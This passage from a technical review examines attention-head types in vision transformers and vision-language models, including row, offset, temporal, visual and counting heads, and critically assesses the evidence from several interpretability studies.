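Nobody seems to have given vision heads the test that defines syntactic heads, although the paired directions that link a fish to the person holding it look similar. The test would need photographs with labelled relations, such as "holding" or "riding", and a head would pass if it attended to the right partner wherever it was in the picture.

Name-mover heads copy a name into the model's prediction. In "After Ana and Luis sat down, Luis handed the menu to", they attend from the last word to "Ana" and raise its score. They belong to a circuit in GPT-2 small that has 26 heads in seven classes, as *HydraHead* (2026) recounts. Some of the other heads in the circuit detect the repeated name so that the name movers avoid it. A late vision head that copies an object's features into the CLS token is loosely similar, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't have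 to choose between two candidates based on which one appeared twice.

### What could produce the image-specific types

The image-specific types have plausible causes in the data, the architecture or the training objective, but few of these have had a proper test:

| Type of head | Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column heads | Patches lie on a grid | An argument from the architecture, but no controlled experiment |
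| Row heads | Bands of similar texture, such as sky | Untested |
| Offsets up and down | Patches lie on a grid | Indirect, from video models |
| Offsets to the right and below | No causal mask | Follows from what a mask blocks, but no training comparison |
| Offset heads in deep layers | Filling in hidden patches | Compared across training objectives, with other differences between the models |
| Figure and background heads | Objects fill regions | Untested |
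| Figure and background heads | DINO training | Tested for similarity to human gaze, but not for the groups themselves |

The row and column patterns in the original ViT's heads must come from regularities in the images rather than from the order in which the model receives the patches. The model learns an embedding for each position from scratch, and attention itself ignores order. If someone rearranged the patches of every training image in the same fixed way, training would therefore proceed as before with the positions renumbered, and row heads would still connect patches that shared a row in the original photographs. This argument doesn't apply to rotary models, whose designers supply rows and columns directly.

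The thought experiment doesn't show which regularities matter. Nearby patches tend to look alike in every direction, but photographs also have horizontal bands of sky, sea and ground. If the bands produce row heads, a model trained on photographs randomly rotated by multiples of 90 degrees should have about as many column heads as row heads.

The grid also explains vertical offsets, since a token exactly one row's length back has no special relevance in a sentence. In a video with 14×14 patches per frame, the same place in the previous frame is 196 tokens back. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) found heads that attend at this kind of constant interval in video generation models. It calls them temporal heads and distinguishes them from spatial heads, which attend within a frame and to adjacent frames.

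However, temporal heads may not be purely positional. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) found that they follow motion more accurately than spatial heads. A head that always attended to the same place in other frames couldn't follow a moving object. It is also unclear how much the model depends on this specialisation. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tracked every temporal head through nine training runs and found that only a minority became much more concentrated. Its ablations did not establish that this concentration improved the videos.

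A causal mask over patches in reading order would block attention to the neighbours to the right and below, but not to those to the left and above. The mask therefore accounts for a difference from GPT-2, but it doesn't explain why vision transformers have heads with vertical offsets. BERT, like vision transformers, has no causal mask, and it has next-token heads but none with vertical offsets. The vertical heads therefore depend on the two-dimensional grid of patches.

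The usefulness of local heads also depends on the task. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that suppressing local processing in a group of heads in video models substantially reduced performance on physics and temporal reasoning but left ImageNet classification largely unaffected. This result is consistent with the small loss of accuracy when an image classifier is trained without position information, and it suggests that classification is a poor test of whether offset heads matter.

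Figure and background heads probably form partly because objects in images span many patches. A sentence about a cat on a sofa may contain one token for each, but in a photograph the cat might fill 50 patches and the sofa 100, so a head that groups tokens by object has many more tokens to group. Researchers could test this by checking whether these heads still form in models trained on pure textures or on images whose objects are no larger than a patch.

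The effect of the training objective has been tested better. The comparison with human gaze used the same photographs and models of the same depth, and DINO still matched human gaze more closely. But the researchers looked for clusters only among the DINO heads. Grouping the label-trained heads in the same way would show whether they also divide into groups that attend to faces, whole figures and backgrounds.

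### Vision-language models as a test

Vision-language models let researchers compare how the same set of heads handles words and image patches. Usually, a vision transformer encodes the image, a small adapter converts the result into tokens for a language model, and the language model processes those tokens along with the words of a question. The studies below examine heads in the language model, not in the vision transformer.

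The decoder's heads are limited evidence about vision transformers because a whole encoder has already processed the patches before they reach the decoder. The decoder also learned from text first and has a causal mask, so its heads show what a text-trained model can adapt to do with images rather than what training on images alone would produce.

### Which decoder heads read the image

In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (December 2024), Bi, Guo and colleagues looked for "visual heads" in nine variants of LLaVA, with decoders of 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. They used 5,700 counting questions with answers from 1 to 7 and measured how much attention each head gave to the image just before the model answered. Their score combined this amount with the concentration of the attention, which ranges from 0 when attention is spread evenly to 1 when it all goes to a single token.

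Attention to the image needs a baseline, as attention distance does. The average input had about 650 tokens, 576 of them from the image, so a head with even attention would give the image 89%. A head can therefore put most of its attention on the image without weighting image tokens more heavily than text tokens. Measuring how concentrated the attention is helps to distinguish such a head from one that favors the image.

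The researchers then divided each decoder into thirds and masked 20 heads at a time. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost this many percentage points:

| Part of the decoder | 20 top-scoring heads | 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| Middle third | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 6.6 | 1.0 |

The paper gives two accuracies for the unmasked model, 75.4% and 77.6%, but the gap between chosen and random heads in the first third is far larger than that discrepancy, so the top heads clearly matter. It is less clear whether they are specifically visual, because all the masking tests used images. Masking the same heads on text-only questions would show whether the model also needs them for language.

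The locations of the visual heads suggest that many were adapted from existing language heads. Scores correlated above 0.8 between variants of the same base model, but below 0.1 between different model families. If training on images had created visual heads from scratch, variants with the same starting weights would be unlikely to have them in the same places.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* casts doubt on choosing heads by their attention. The researchers had ten models name the main object in photographs while repeatedly blocking the flow of image information through different sets of heads. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the answer's score from which heads were unblocked. On average, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variance in the score for each of the ten models. A head's contribution did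 not necessarily correlate with how much attention it gave to the image.

Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of this. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score. The most important heads were in the middle and late layers, which seems to conflict with the damage Bi and colleagues saw from masking early ones. This may be because the interventions differ. Blocking only the image-to-text path leaves the rest of a head working, while masking an early head changes the input to every later layer.

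### Heads for particular mental tasks

A head that reads the image could still serve many purposes. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, tried to separate these by breaking 1,409 questions into 5,744 smaller ones. Each smaller question belonged to one of eight cognitive functions:

- *Mainly visual*: low-level perception (such as colour or position), high-level perception (such as recognising objects), and recall of visual knowledge.
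- *Mainly linguistic*: extracting information, recalling knowledge, mathematical reasoning, inference, and decision-making.

For every head and function, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the head's output whether the model was answering a question involving that function. Chance accuracy was 50%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads yielded accuracy above 90% across the eight functions. About 2% did so for high-level perception, another 2% for mathematics, and under 1% for each of the rest. The classifier also received the average output of the head's whole layer, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the head alone.

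The researchers then suppressed the top 10% of heads for each function in six models. The effects were sometimes large. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on the mathematical questions was 65.9% with random heads suppressed and zero with the chosen heads suppressed. The difference was much smaller for high-level perception in the 7B version, where accuracy was 84.6% with random heads suppressed and 73.2% with the chosen heads suppressed.

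A score of zero can mean that the model has lost one ability or that its answers have broken down entirely. Suppressing the heads for another function usually did less damage, which supports some specialisation. But suppressing the language recall heads in the 3B model also made it fail 83% of the mathematical questions it had previously answered correctly. Jiang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which reasoning depends on recall. It could also mean that the two groups contain heads the whole model needs, and 18% of the functional heads in the 7B model served more than one function.

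Results on ordinary benchmarks were less consistent than the paper claims. It reports a significant drop across all six models, but when the researchers suppressed high-level perception heads on the OK-VQA benchmark, only one model lost more than 3 percentage points, falling from 54% to 7%, and two others improved slightly.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task, counting, which makes the heads' roles easier to identify. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 100 pairs of images of black dots. The two images in each pair had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. While the model processed one image, they replaced a single head's output with its output for the other image and measured how far the answer shifted. By their threshold, 43 of the decoder's 784 heads (5.5%) were important.

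The same kind of replacement, applied to whole layers, shows where the number is at each stage. Up to about layer 15 it is in the image tokens. Over the next layers it moves to the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. To interpret individual heads, the researchers converted each head's output into the words it most supports, and described four types:

- *Visual grounding heads*, mostly in layer 1, attend to objects and carry features such as colour and shape.
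- *Cross-modal routing heads*, mostly in layers 18 to 24, move information from the image to the text.
- *Counting aggregation heads*, in late layers, pay less attention to the image and support the word for the final number.
- *Awareness heads*, of which there are two, respond to whether any object is present and to how hard the count is.

The boundary between routing and aggregation heads is blurry. The main text defines routing heads partly by the number words in their output, while the appendix describes them as not directly encoding numbers. The paper's example of a routing head, head 23 in layer 19, supports the correct number most strongly in 14% of images, compared with 55% for a typical aggregation head, which is a difference of degree. One aggregation head also gives 31% of its attention to the image.

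Aggregation heads resemble name movers more than they resemble any head in a vision transformer. Both act late and write an answer that earlier layers have computed. The visual part of the task is mostly done by the time aggregation heads act.

Few of these heads are likely to be used only for counting. Che and colleagues found that counting shared more than a third of its 20 most important heads with tasks that require reasoning, but very few with recognising colours. Yang and colleagues found similar sharing in V-JEPA, a video transformer with no language decoder. Of the 96 most important heads for recognising actions, 57 were also among the 96 most important for recognising objects, compared with 24 expected by chance. Naming a head after the task researchers tested can therefore be misleading, because many other tasks may use it too.

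These studies trace information from the image to the answer, so none shows whether the decoder develops row, column or offset heads among the image tokens. Aligned attention maps of these tokens would show this. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL with LLaVA-1.5 would be useful because Qwen2.5-VL gives its decoder the spatial coordinates of each image token, while LLaVA-1.5 numbers the tokens in a single sequence, like words. If vertical offsets appeared in both, the decoder must have learned the grid from the images, as the original ViT did.
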